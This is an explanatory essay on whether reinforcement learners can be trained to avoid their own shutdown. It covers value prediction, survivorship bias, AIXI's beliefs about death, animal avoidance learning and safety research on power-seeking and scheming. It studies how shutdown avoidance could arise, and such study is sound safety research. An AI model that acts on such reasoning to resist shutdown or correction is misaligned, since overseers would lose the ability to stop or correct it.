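# Can a learner be reinforced against its own shutdown when no update follows it?

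## What is the puzzle about learning from one's own shutdown?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error. The system acts, its surroundings change, and it receives a numerical score called the reward. An algorithm then adjusts the system so that behaviour followed by high reward becomes more common. Engineers have used the method to train backgammon and Go programs, robots, ride-hailing dispatchers and, more recently, language models.

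AI safety researchers have long worried that a system trained with rewards might come to resist being switched off. This is puzzling because reward changes a system only by adjusting its parameters, the stored numbers that determine how it acts, and those adjustments end when the system is switched off for good. The system therefore can't learn from whatever it did to bring about the shutdown. If it still avoids shutdown, the avoidance has some other cause, and how to prevent it depends on what that cause is.

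### How reward changes a learner

The *learner* is the system whose parameters change in response to reward, and an *update* is one such change. At each step the learner is in some *state* (such as a robot's position or the text of a conversation so far), takes an *action*, and receives a *reward*. Its *policy*, π, gives the probability of each action in each state.

Actions often pay off late, so the algorithms credit an action with everything that comes after it. This total is the *return*:

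$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The return is the sum of all rewards from now on, with each reward multiplied by γ once for every step of delay. The *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1. *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety group Redwood Research, stresses that this discounted sum is what reinforces an individual action in reinforcement learning. Suppose a cleaning robot earns a reward of 1 for every minute of work, and γ is 0.9. If it works forever, its return is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, which adds up to 10.

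The learner can't see its future rewards, so many algorithms have it predict them. Its *value estimate* V(s) is its prediction of the return from state s. Kevin Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the usual rule for improving the prediction, which goes by the name of temporal-difference learning:

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s), \qquad V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,\delta$$

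Here s′ is the next state and α is a small step size. The *prediction error* δ is the reward just received, plus the discounted prediction from the new state, minus the old prediction. If δ is positive, things went better than predicted and the estimate rises. If the robot's estimate starts at 0, then after the first minute δ is 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 1, and with α at 0.1 the estimate rises to 0.1. After a thousand minutes the estimate is very close to 10, where it stops changing because δ is 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = 0.

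Q-learning, a widely used variant, keeps a separate estimate Q(s, a) for each action in each state:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

The learner makes the same comparison as before, using the highest estimate among the next actions to represent future reward. It then mostly picks the action with the highest estimate.

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy itself. With θ for the parameters, the basic rule is

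$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, G_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

which reads: move the parameters in the direction that makes the action just taken likelier, in proportion to the return that followed it. Say the robot turns left or right with equal probability, and its parameters are one preference score for each direction. It turns left, and a return of 2 follows. With α at 0.1, the chance of turning left next time goes from 50% to about 55%. A return of −2 would have taken it to about 45%. The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) cautions that the gradient is only a local direction, with no guarantee that the learner ends up at the best policy overall. In practice engineers often subtract a baseline from the return, usually the value estimate, so that an action becomes likelier only if it did better than predicted.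 Many systems also put δ in the place of the full return, which lets the policy change after a single step.

The timing of these updates matters. In *episodic* training, the learner acts in separate runs, and the environment resets after each one. By convention, the return after a run ends counts as zero, which is how the learner learns from ordinary endings. Suppose the robot's estimate has settled at 10 and the run ends after one more reward of 1. Then δ = 1 + 0 − 10 = −9, and the estimate drops to 9.1. In *online* learning, the learner keeps updating while it does its job, whether or not it had a separate training phase first. In *frozen deployment*, engineers fix the parameters before release, and the system acts without learning further from reward.

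### The argument in steps

Let *final shutdown* be the event after which a learner never gets another update. The argument is then short:

1. Reward changes a learner's behaviour only through updates.
2. An update can respond only to what has already happened and has reached the algorithm as data.
3. No update comes after final shutdown.
4. So no update responds to final shutdown, and none penalises the behaviour that led to it.

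In the robot's case, the −9 is never computed. The value estimate in its memory is still 10, and its chance of repeating its last action is unchanged. For the same reason, if the robot cooperated by rolling up to the switch, no update reinforces that behavior. A missing update is different from an update with a return of zero, which would strongly discourage the last action when compared with a baseline of 10.

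How much behaviour goes unscored depends on the algorithm. A learner that updates after every step leaves only the last step unscored, while one that waits until the end of each run leaves the whole final run unscored, including any early moves that led to the shutdown.

Sultan Majeed's doctoral thesis *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives perhaps the clearest scholarly version of the puzzle. Standard theory assumes that the exchange between agent and environment never halts. Majeed observes that such an agent can experience only "suspensions", in which someone stops it for repairs and it later comes back on with a jump in its history, like a patient's memory after a coma. After enough suspensions, the agent could work out from its own record that gaps occur. It has no comparable record of a permanent stop, and Majeed concludes that death does not exist for it. Designers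 could send a very low reward after a suspension to teach the agent to avoid such situations, but Majeed warns that this could be expensive, and it requires that the agent come back.

Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023), on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training, contains a more general form of the point. Carlsmith defines an episode as the span of time after an action within which training can punish a model for ignoring the consequences, regardless of what engineers call an episode. If training runs from the first of January to the first of July, no gradient can have been sensitive to consequences more than six months after an action, so training cannot have punished the model for ignoring them. The span is often much shorter, perhaps ten minutes. Final shutdown is the extreme case, in which the span is zero.

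A user of LessWrong, a discussion forum popular with people who work on AI risk, also raised the puzzle by asking why an AI would want not to be shut down. The user wrote that evolution explains the human fear of death, but asked how a neural network would compute the utility of being off, a condition found nowhere in its training. The user argued that adding a constant to the loss function, the score that training minimises, ought to turn a system that values being on into one that values being off, yet the gradients would be identical. This is right for a fixed loss, but not for rewards that accumulate over a lifetime of variable length. Most of the replies didn't really address the point about gradients. They said that a capable system with nearly any goal would see that it can't achieve the goal while switched off. That may well be true, but it doesn't explain how training could produce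 the preference, which is what the user had asked.

I think the argument is sound for any system that meets its premises, but its conclusion is narrow. It covers only the direct effect of one shutdown on the learner that undergoes it. Earlier updates, made in response to warnings, pauses or falling predictions, could still have shaped the learner's behaviour around the switch. The argument also applies only when the shutdown is final, and in practice fewer shutdowns are final than the word suggests.

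### Which events count as shutdown?

People use "shutdown" for at least six different events, and for most of them an update can follow.

| Event | What stops and what goes on | Can an update on it follow? |
|---|---|---|
| Episode end | One run stops; the same learner starts another | Yes; in episodic training this is a normal moment for one |
| Interruption | The learner pauses, or an operator overrides it, and then it resumes | Yes, if the steps around the gap stay in the data |
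| One copy stops, shared parameters remain | A running process ends; its parameters survive in storage or in other copies | Yes, if the copy's record reaches the trainer |
| Rollback to a checkpoint | Operators restore an earlier saved version and discard later updates | Yes, for the restored version, on whatever records survive |
| Retirement of frozen parameters | A model that had already stopped learning goes out of service | No, but none was due before retirement either |
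| Final shutdown of an online learner | Acting and learning end together | No |

Experiments on "shutdown" or "death" mostly concern events near the top of the table. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes an off-switch environment where one tile has a 50% chance of holding the agent in place until the episode ends, with the agent losing 1 point per step. Episodes last at most 100 steps. The environment then resets, and the algorithm can learn from the loss as it would from any other. Death in a video game usually works the same way. In *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning* (2025), a player that runs into lava stays in the episode as an observer whose actions do nothing, and the game continues until everyone has died. The developers expect models to be able to learn that a dead player achieves nothing more, which is possible because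 the learner continues after the player dies.

*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) reserves the word "mortal" for agents that face losing all capacity to act or recover, which is harsher than reaching a terminal state and being reset. From the agent's perspective, the loss is total even if someone else later restores some of its parts. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, define death more simply, as the agent receiving no more percepts and taking no more actions. In their mathematics, a policy is a function from histories that end in a percept, so if no percept comes, the function has no input and the interaction halts.

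In the row on copies, a process can end while the learner continues. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) describes two agents with the same learning rule. One writes its updated state to storage and terminates, and a new process starts from that state; the other runs without a break. The difference matters a great deal in that work's theory of consciousness, but it doesn't affect reinforcement, provided the record of what the first process did gets into the stored parameters. A shutdown that enters the training data in this way is a *recorded shutdown*. It can reward or penalise behaviour like any other event, even though one running copy is gone. If the record is lost with the copy, the shutdown has no effect on the surviving parameters.

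Rollback is the strangest of the six cases. If an online learner picks up a bad habit on Tuesday and its operators restore Monday's version, the habit is gone because they chose another version, not because an update penalised it. Monday's version has no trace of what Tuesday's did unless someone gives it the logs. Retirement raises a similar question, since engineers can train a new model on the old one's records. If they start the new model from the old parameters, retirement was not the learner's final shutdown.

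### Learners that keep updating in use

The argument is true of a frozen model but has no practical consequence, because nothing that happens to the model in use updates it, whether that is praise, failure or shutdown. The puzzle matters in practice only for learners that keep updating after deployment. *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) argues that such learning should become the norm. It describes the prevailing practice as "train-then-fix", in which engineers train a policy, freeze it, wait for performance to decay and then retrain. The famous game-playing systems, from TD-Gammon to AlphaGo, all competed with frozen policies. The paper holds that a deployed system should never stop learning if it still receives a trustworthy reward signal and its world is too complex to master in advance.

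Two of its examples were already in use. Cursor Tab, a code-completion system, was handling over 400 million requests a day and was trained with a policy-gradient method on developers' responses to its suggestions. Deploying a version and collecting the data for the next update took 1.5 to 2 hours. The company reported 21% fewer suggestions and a 28% higher acceptance rate. In 2021, the ride-hailing firm Lyft deployed a dispatch system that updated its value estimates from live matches between riders and drivers. Lyft attributed more than $30 million a year in extra revenue to the system.

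The two systems differ in whether they look ahead, which bears on shutdown. Cursor Tab's objective, as Behdin and colleagues write it, contains a single-step reward. Nothing that happens after the developer's response to a suggestion enters the return for that suggestion, so the system's continued operation is not part of the calculation. Lyft's dispatcher does have to look ahead, because each match moves a driver and changes which matches are possible next. If Lyft switched it off for good one evening, the evening's last decisions would go unscored, as the argument describes. A taxi dispatcher is no cause for worry, but the structure would be the same in a more capable learner.

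Behdin and colleagues discuss shutdown when they consider how to evaluate continual learners. Researchers often judge these learners by average reward over the long run, which makes sense only if the average doesn't depend on where the learner starts. This requires, roughly, that the learner can always get from one situation to another. Shutdowns and irreversible failures break that condition, and the position paper recommends measures with weaker assumptions.

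### Reinforcement, reasoning and selection

Imagine three cleaning robots that all steer clear of the corridor with the off switch.

Operators often paused the first robot in that corridor during training. Each pause reduced its reward, and updates made the robot less likely to take the corridor. This is reinforcement in the strict sense, and it doesn't require the robot to have any concept of shutdown. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner argues that reward strengthens the computations that led to it and does not automatically become something the system pursues. A robot rewarded for putting trash away learns habits for handling trash, but it may or may not also come to care about reward.

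Training gave another robot a goal, say a clean building, and enough understanding to predict that it can't clean without power. It has never been near an off switch, but it avoids the corridor on the first day because it has worked out what the switch would do. Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár's *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) proves that an agent like this is likely to avoid shutdown, assuming it has learned some goal consistent with its training rewards and then faces a choice about shutdown in a new situation. The agents that Martin and colleagues study also assign a value to death in advance, using a model of their environment, so they don't need an update after it. The four-step argument doesn't apply to this kind of reasoning, though it does raise the question of why training would produce the goal.

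The last robot is one of a hundred, each with its own fixed habits. Those that wander into the corridor are switched off. A month later, most of the remaining robots avoid the corridor, though none has changed its habits. This is *selection*, a change in which learners exist. Humans got their fear of death the same way, since nobody learned it by dying. Selection need not produce anything that aims at survival. As Turner notes, evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing creatures that pursue it. Selecting for reward selects just as strongly for whatever reliably goes along with reward, which often includes staying switched on.

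The three robots look alike from the outside, so the evidence has to come from their histories. If a robot's avoidance was reinforced, its training record should contain earlier updates, in similar situations, where the return was low. Avoidance that comes from reasoning can appear without any precedent, and should disappear when shutdown would no longer interfere with the robot's goal. To detect selection, one has to look at the whole population, including the robots that did not survive.

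Real systems can mix these causes. In the multi-agent game with the lava, each player learns from reward in the ordinary way, but players that survive longer also collect more experience to train on. *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning* describes a concern that this extra experience would let the better players pull further ahead, but reports no such effect over 100 million steps of interaction.

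## What does a learner come to believe about danger if it only ever sees itself survive?

Because no update follows a final shutdown, the learner's record leaves out the danger, and the risky action can look like the better one.

An invented example with small numbers shows how. The cleaning robot earns 1 per step in its *normal state*, which is therefore worth 10 at a discount factor of 0.9. Now and then it enters a *warning state*, where it has two options:

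- *Carry on* pays 1. Half the time final shutdown comes next; otherwise the robot returns to the normal state.
- *Dodge* pays 0 and always leads back to the normal state.

Warnings are so rare that the normal state stays worth 10. If the time after shutdown counts as zero reward, the true values are:

$$Q(\text{carry on}) = 1 + 0.9 \times (0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 0) = 5.5$$

$$Q(\text{dodge}) = 0 + 0.9 \times 10 = 9$$

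The robot should dodge, but suppose it uses Q-learning and updates only when it survives. Each time it carries on and survives, its estimate for carrying on moves toward 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. Each dodge moves its estimate for dodging toward 9. Attempts that end in shutdown change neither estimate, so the robot learns to carry on. If both estimates start at 0 and the step size is 0.1, one survived attempt and one dodge are enough to put carrying on ahead, at 1.0 to 0.9.

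An update after shutdown would have corrected the estimate. Its target would have been 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1, and an estimate pulled toward 10 half the time and toward 1 the other half settles around 5.5. Without that update, the estimate doesn't depend on the risk. Carrying on is the better choice only if the chance of shutdown is below one in nine, yet a robot that survived a 99% chance of shutdown would still move its estimate toward 10.

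A policy-gradient learner has the same problem. If it picks each action half the time and its baseline is 9.5, the average of the returns it has seen, then carrying on and surviving beats the baseline by 0.5, while dodging falls short by 0.5. The updates therefore make carrying on more likely. Many such robots won't last long, but that selection doesn't enter any robot's updates.

### The observation selection effect

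The robot's record suffers from an *observation selection effect*: the evidence comes only from cases that left an observer to collect it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, study the effect in estimates of natural disasters that could have ended humanity. In their simplest model, a catastrophe had a 50% chance of happening in some past period, and humanity had a 10% chance of surviving it if it did. Given that humans are here to ask, the probability that it happened is

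$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.1}{0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.1} \approx 9\%$$

Survivors who estimate the risk of an event from their own history tend to greatly underestimate it. The error grows as the event becomes more lethal, and when nobody survives the event, as with a learner's final shutdown, the historical record gives no information about the risk.

The online essay *Against Anthropic Shadow* argues that risk estimates don't need correcting for the fact that an observer only ever sees itself survive, though its author says they are extremely uncertain. The robot's mistake is cruder than anything in that dispute, because Q-learning doesn't estimate how likely survival was. A more careful learner would start with some suspicion that the warning is dangerous and revise it based on what happens.

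### An ideal learner that keeps surviving

Martin and colleagues study Marcus Hutter's AIXI, the most powerful learner of this careful kind. AIXI is a mathematical idealisation that no computer can run. It considers every computable hypothesis about its environment and initially gives more weight to simpler ones. After each *percept* (an observation and a reward), it reweights the hypotheses by Bayes' rule, then takes the action with the highest expected reward.

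Since death in this theory means that no further percept comes, it shows up as missing probability. Normally the probabilities of all possible next percepts add up to 1. After the robot carries on in the warning state, they add up to only one half, because half the time nothing arrives. Mathematicians call a distribution with such a shortfall a *semimeasure*, and the shortfall is the *semimeasure loss*:

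$$L(h, a) = 1 - \sum_{e} \nu(e \mid h, a)$$

Here ν is the environment, h is the history so far, a is the action and e runs over the possible percepts. Martin and colleagues interpret L as the chance of dying at that step. They show that a value-maximising agent treats death exactly like a permanent state with zero reward, so its attitude to death depends on whether its other rewards are positive or negative.

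Any risky environment can be turned into a safe one by scaling up its percept probabilities until they add to 1. In the safe version of the robot's world, carrying on always leads back to the normal state. Three theorems describe what AIXI comes to believe.

Theorem 9 covers environments that really are safe. There, AIXI's estimate of the chance of death goes to zero, as it should.

By Theorem 10, AIXI's belief in the true environment relative to its belief in the safe twin never rises in a risky environment, and it falls whenever AIXI survives a real risk. This follows from Bayes' rule, because whatever percept AIXI receives after surviving was more probable under the twin. Each survival multiplies the ratio of the two beliefs by the chance of survival, which is one half in the warning state.

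Suppose a Bayesian robot starts with even odds between two hypotheses: carrying on leads to shutdown half the time, or it never does.

| Warnings survived by carrying on | Belief that the warning is dangerous | Estimated chance of shutdown | Estimated value of carrying on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% | 7.75 |
| 1 | 33% | 17% | 8.50 |
| 2 | 20% | 10% | 9.10 |
| 5 | 3% | 1.5% | 9.86 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.05% | 9.996 |

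Dodging is worth 9, so at first this robot dodges. If something makes it carry on twice and it survives both times, it switches to carrying on, and each further survival makes it more confident. Its reasoning is sound, because if half of all such robots faced a harmless warning, nearly all those that had survived ten times would be right to carry on. But a robot whose warning is dangerous draws the same conclusion, and only its own death could correct it.

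Theorem 11 extends this to the limit. Along the actions AIXI actually takes, its estimate of the chance of death at the next step goes to zero, whatever the true chance is. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. The safe twin of a computable environment is itself computable, so AIXI has it among its hypotheses.
2. While AIXI survives, the twin explains every percept at least as well as the true environment does.
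3. A bound from Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction caps the total expected squared gap between AIXI's predictions and the twin's. A finite total over endless steps means that the gap at each step shrinks to zero.
4. The twin's probabilities always add up to 1. In the limit AIXI's do too, which leaves nothing over for death.

The proof of Theorem 11 depends on the starting weights that AIXI uses, so the theorem doesn't hold for every Bayesian learner. Theorem 10 needs only that the learner's hypotheses include both the true environment and its safe twin. A limit is also an odd result for agents that can die. If the robot keeps carrying on, each warning halves its chance of still being there, so almost no robot gets near the limit. The theorem describes which way belief moves while the learner survives.

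Hutter has since questioned whether the shortfall should count as death. In AIXI the hypotheses are programs, some of which stop producing output, and no algorithm can filter out all of these. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the missing probability can just as naturally be read as ignorance, meaning that a hypothesis has nothing to predict. They know of no strong argument that it tends to coincide with a real chance of death. This doesn't change the algebra of the theorems, but it weakens the claim that AIXI's number estimates its own chance of death.

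Their paper also contains a "perilous" environment much like the warning state. Action 1 is safe and gives a reward of 1, while action 2 gives a reward of 2 but ends the run half the time. If each step's reward has half the weight of the one before, always choosing action 1 is worth 1 and always choosing action 2 is worth 2/3. A learner that counted only the histories in which it survived would value action 2 at 2, and so would choose it.

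### Dangers on paths not taken

AIXI can survive indefinitely without concluding that it is immortal. Martin and colleagues give the example of an agent beside a cliff. One action is safe and brings the same percept every time, and the other is a jump off the cliff, which means certain death. AIXI never jumps. As long as it stays put, the true environment and a version of it in which the agent can't die make identical predictions, so AIXI's relative belief in the two never changes. It can therefore always go on thinking that the jump might kill it.

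The Bayesian robot in the table does the same if nobody interferes. It starts out dodging, and because dodging produces no evidence about carrying on, its suspicion stays at 50%. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) describes the broader fact that AIXI learns to predict the value of the actions it takes, but generally not of those it doesn't take.

So survival reduces a learner's fear of a risk only if the learner keeps taking that risk. AIXI's initial fears come from the hypotheses it starts with, which need not be good ones. Critics have long worried that AIXI would drop an anvil on its own head because it has no concept of a body that houses its memory. *The Problem with AIXI*, a dialogue, considers whether suitable rewards could teach AIXI to avoid this, but one speaker objects that punishment would come too late once the anvil has landed.

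### Survivors' data in ordinary learners

The theorems don't apply to an ordinary learner, because it has no list of possible worlds. Its table of value estimates holds one number per action and no prior probability of danger. The evidence is still biased, though, and the effect is if anything worse. The Bayesian robot had to survive two warnings before it preferred carrying on, whereas the Q-learner ranked the actions wrongly after surviving once and dodging once.

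In *Arrive and Survive*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) found the same bias in contrastive reinforcement learning, which trains simulated robots to reach goals by using the places they later reached in a run as examples of success. If a fall or collision ends the run, the standard method takes its examples from the steps before the failure and treats them as a complete future. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a future of 10 steps has about 10% of the weight of an endless one, and a future of 500 steps has over 99%. The standard method scales both up to 100%, which inflates the short one about tenfold. Li and colleagues prove that the resulting values are never too low, and that the inflation is worse the sooner failure comes.

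This can ruin training. Early on, most runs end quickly in failure, and the method reinforces the actions that led to it. Some of the robots learned to reach the goal, but so fast that they crashed or fell right afterwards. The correction estimates how much of the future each action leaves intact and restores that factor to the scores. Across twelve tasks, the corrected robots spent at least as much time at the goal as the uncorrected ones, and much more in nine.

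The correction needs only one bit of information per run, namely whether the run ended in failure. Li and colleagues had that bit because the training program kept running after every fall. A learner facing final shutdown doesn't get it, and reweighting its surviving data can't recover the missing failures.

A record without failures isn't always misleading, though. In *offline* reinforcement learning, an algorithm learns from a fixed set of recorded behaviour and, in many versions, avoids actions that the record doesn't cover. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that people often collect such data with competent policies, or step in before anything catastrophic happens. Staying close to the data is then fairly safe, even if much of the behaviour in it is poor. What the robot learns depends on why its record contains no shutdowns. A learner that stays close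 to the record will dodge if the operators who produced it always dodged, but will carry on if the record comes from robots that carried on and got lucky.

A learner can also miss danger when its data is complete. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) considers planners that predict only the average outcome of an action. Two environments can have the same average even though a shortcut is safe in one and sometimes leads to a permanent trap in the other. The planner acts identically in both, so it must lose time in at least one. If an episode lasts 100 planning steps, the shortcut takes 20 steps and the planner gets trapped half the time, its losses across the two environments total at least 20 steps.

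### Learning for a lifetime without resets

Most theory of reinforcement learning avoids these problems by assuming that the learner can recover from any mistake, which a learner with a single life can't count on. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, illustrate the difficulty with a choice they call "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The learner has no evidence about which is which, and it can't try both.

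One response is to explore anyway. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that an agent designed to become optimal eventually in every computable environment will be destroyed or incapacitated, assuming that the real world offers no path to near-maximal reward for ever. Such an agent can't permanently give up any behaviour, because in some possible world, identical to its own so far, one more attempt would bring maximal reward for ever. It therefore keeps trying everything. If some behaviour has at least a fixed chance of destroying it, and the opportunity keeps coming back, its chance of surviving falls to zero. Otherwise, it eventually becomes unable to bring about its own destruction, which the paper calls incapacitation.

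Even a small risk per step makes long survival unlikely. At one in a thousand per step, the chance of lasting 5,000 steps is under 1%. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark for learners that never get a reset, makes the same calculation for any risk per step that stays above some minimum.

AIXI is not optimal in this demanding sense, and it may stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues give an example in which one action always gives a reward of 0.5, and another gives 0 until some unknown date, which may never come, and 1 from then on. At first the uncertain action is worth trying. After a failed attempt at step 100, the agent is about 99% sure that the date will never come, and it settles for 0.5. This caution protects an agent from traps, but it may also keep the agent from ever finding out whether the caution was justified.

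The other solution is for the learner to get information about danger from someone else. *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (2025) describes a learner inspired by how young animals pick up fear from others. It has a memory that needs only a few examples, and an added internal reward deters it from terminal states it has never entered.

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) let the learner ask a mentor to show what they would do in the current situation. The learner never observes its chance of catastrophe, because in real life it would see only whether one happened. In the worst case, any algorithm that asks less and less often is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy is simple enough to learn and advice about one situation is a good guide to similar ones, there is an algorithm whose total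 extra risk, compared with the mentor's, goes to zero, as does the rate at which it asks. The 2025 paper extends this to learners that also have to earn reward. In the warning state, a mentor who dodges would show the robot the right action without a single shutdown. But both guarantees are relative to the mentor, so a robot whose mentor always carried on would learn to carry on too.

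## Can value prediction reinforce an escape from a shutdown that never happened?

Value prediction can reinforce such an escape if the learner already expects little from the situation it escapes, because even an uneventful step is then better than predicted. The robot that learned to carry on never had such a low prediction.

### A prediction error without an event

Suppose that each shutdown in the warning state merely ends an episode, and that the training program makes its update before starting the robot again. A robot that has always carried on then values the warning state at 5.5. One day it dodges for the first time. It earns nothing and arrives in the normal state, which is worth 10:

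$$\delta = 0 + 0.9 \times 10 - 5.5 = +3.5$$

No shutdown took place and the reward was zero, yet the error is positive because the robot moved from a low-value state to a high-value one. If shutdowns leave no record, the robot learns only from the times it survived, which have raised its estimate of the warning state's value to 10. The same dodge then gives δ = 9 − 10 = −1.

In *actor-critic* methods, this error adjusts both the value estimate (the *critic*) and the policy (the *actor*). If the robot's policy gives dodging a 5% chance and the step size is 0.1, an error of +3.5 raises that chance to about 9%, while an error of −1 lowers it to about 4%.

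| What the robot's record contains | Value of the warning state | δ after a dodge | δ after carrying on and surviving | δ after carrying on and shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survivals and shutdowns | 5.5 | +3.5 | +4.5 | −4.5 |
| Survivals only | 10 | −1 | 0 | no update |

A low value for the warning state reinforces any action that leads out of it, including carrying on and surviving by luck, which gets a larger boost than dodging does. As long as shutdowns are recorded, their errors of −4.5 cancel the boosts for carrying on, on average, and dodging is reinforced more overall.

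Now suppose the operators stop recording, so that the next shutdown will be final. The robot still starts from an estimate of 5.5, and its next dodge still gives an error of +3.5. But each dodge moves the estimate toward 9, so the errors shrink to 3.15, then 2.8, and keep shrinking. Ten dodges in a row raise the chance of dodging to about 60%, and further dodges never raise it much past 75%. Each time the robot tries carrying on and survives, the estimate moves toward 10. Once the estimate passes 9, dodging gives a negative error, and the updates begin to discourage it.

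With a 50% risk, few robots that carry on survive long enough to unlearn the danger. With a 20% risk, the recorded value would be 8.2 and dodging would still be the better choice, but six survivals in a row would push the estimate past 9. About a quarter of the robots that kept carrying on would survive that many times. The estimate therefore drifts back up unless something renews the low value.

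### How animals learn to avoid a shock

Psychologists faced the same problem decades before AI researchers did. In a typical experiment, a light comes on in one half of a box, and a shock follows seconds later unless the animal jumps a barrier into the other half. Animals learn to jump before the shock. But a successful jump is followed only by the absence of a shock, which is also true of most other moments in the animal's life. *Safety out of control* (Lloyd and Dayan, 2016) reviews the long debate over how that absence could reinforce anything.

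Orval Mowrer proposed an answer in 1947, known as *two-factor theory*. The first factor is Pavlovian conditioning, through which the animal comes to fear the light because shocks follow it. The second is ordinary reinforcement, in which jumping away from the light reduces the animal's fear, and this relief strengthens the jump. In this theory, the animal is escaping the warning light, and avoiding the shock is a by-product.

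Lloyd and Dayan explain how the theory fits the actor-critic scheme. The critic learns negative values for the states that lead up to the shock. Jumping then produces a positive prediction error, which makes the actor more likely to jump. Some drug experiments support this division between critic and actor. When D2 dopamine receptors are blocked, animals can still learn that a signal predicts a shock, but they are worse at learning to avoid it.

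The closest animal counterpart to an escape from a shutdown that never happened is an experiment described by Moutoussis, Shahar and colleagues (2018) in *Computation in Psychotherapy, or How Computational Psychiatry Can Aid Learning-Based Psychological Therapies*. Rodents first received inescapable shocks about ten seconds after a light. The experimenters then opened an escape route and switched off the shocks at the same time. Over the next 20 trials, the animals jumped sooner and sooner. No jump prevented a shock, so the reinforcement must have come from what the animals had learned earlier.

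The habit also wore off. An animal that jumped a little late spent time in a state it had feared, and nothing bad happened there, so the value of that state rose and the animal jumped later still. After 270 trials, the animals stayed put past the time when the shock used to come. A temporal-difference model reproduces both the quick learning and the slow decline. The rodents were right to stop jumping because the danger was gone, but a robot would go through the same decline if its shutdowns continued and merely stopped being recorded.

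*Avoidance learning* (Krypotos, Effting and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment in which dogs learned to jump at the sound of a buzzer. The experimenters then played the buzzer repeatedly without a shock, which normally removes fear, but the dogs kept jumping. This is hard to explain if fear drives the response, as Mowrer held. It is easier to explain with an actor-critic learner, which stores its policy separately from its predictions. Once the critic stops predicting harm, the outcome of a jump is no longer better than predicted, but it is not much worse either, so the learned preference for jumping can last a long time.

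Martin Seligman and James Johnston explain the dogs' behavior differently. In their theory, a dog expects a shock if it stays and no shock if it jumps. Because it always jumps, it never finds out that staying has become safe, which is the same position AIXI was in beside its cliff.

Brain scans give mixed support to the idea that avoidance depends on prediction errors. Kim, Shimojo and O'Doherty (2006), in *Is Avoiding an Aversive Outcome Rewarding?*, scanned 16 people who chose between actions with a 60% or a 30% chance of avoiding a one-dollar loss. On other trials they could win a dollar. The medial orbitofrontal cortex, which responds to monetary gains, also became more active after an avoided loss. But the researchers found no reward prediction error signal on the avoidance trials. With 16 people, that is weak evidence against the actor-critic account. The results do suggest that the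 brain can treat a non-event as a reward without showing the prediction error signal that the algorithm would use.

It also matters whether the escape ends the warning signal. In many experiments, the jump ends the signal as well as preventing the shock. According to the review *What Behavioral Abilities Emerged at Key Milestones in Human Brain Evolution?*, crabs, ants and honeybees seem to learn only if their action ends the signal. Dogs can learn even when the signal stays on. When the robot dodges into the normal state, the positive error comes at once. If the warning light stayed on after the dodge, the robot's estimate would remain low, and the error would come only once the moment for shutdown had passed. The robot would need to keep track of time to benefit from that error.

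All of these animals survived their shocks, so their predictions of harm came from harm they had experienced. Krypotos and colleagues count this reliance on experience as a failing of two-factor theory, because in nature the first encounter with a danger may be fatal. A learner facing final shutdown has the same problem, so its low value prediction has to come from something other than experience of that shutdown.

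### Shutdowns on record

The simplest source of a low predicted value for a shutdown warning is a recorded shutdown, either one that ended an earlier episode or one that stopped a single robot in a fleet with shared parameters. The update lowers the value of the warning state for every later run and every other copy. If the warning looks the same before a final shutdown, the policy will respond the same way, because it has no information that distinguishes the two cases. Avoidance reinforced by recorded shutdowns therefore carries over to a final shutdown that is never recorded.

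A learner can lose such a lesson as training continues. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) studies deep Q-networks, which use a neural network in place of a table of Q-values. In one of the paper's games, a player on a hill earns more the higher it climbs, but if it climbs too far it falls and the run ends. The network soon learned to stay back from the edge. With further training it went back to climbing all the way, and it kept falling occasionally for as long as it learned.

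This happened because a learner that successfully avoids the edge collects almost no new examples of falling, and the old ones become a tiny share of the training data. Since the network uses the same parameters for all positions, updates elsewhere on the hill gradually change its estimates near the edge. A table doesn't have this problem, because each entry changes only when the learner visits that state again.

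Lipton and colleagues added a second network, the *fear model*, which estimates the probability that a state leads to catastrophe within a set number of steps. It trains on a permanent store of the states that came before past catastrophes. The algorithm subtracts a penalty in proportion to the fear:

$$\text{target} = r + \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - \lambda F(s')$$

Here F(s′) is the estimated probability of catastrophe from the next state, and λ sets its weight. In the hill game, every learner with a fear model stopped falling within 14 runs. Replaying the catastrophes more often without a fear model did not help.

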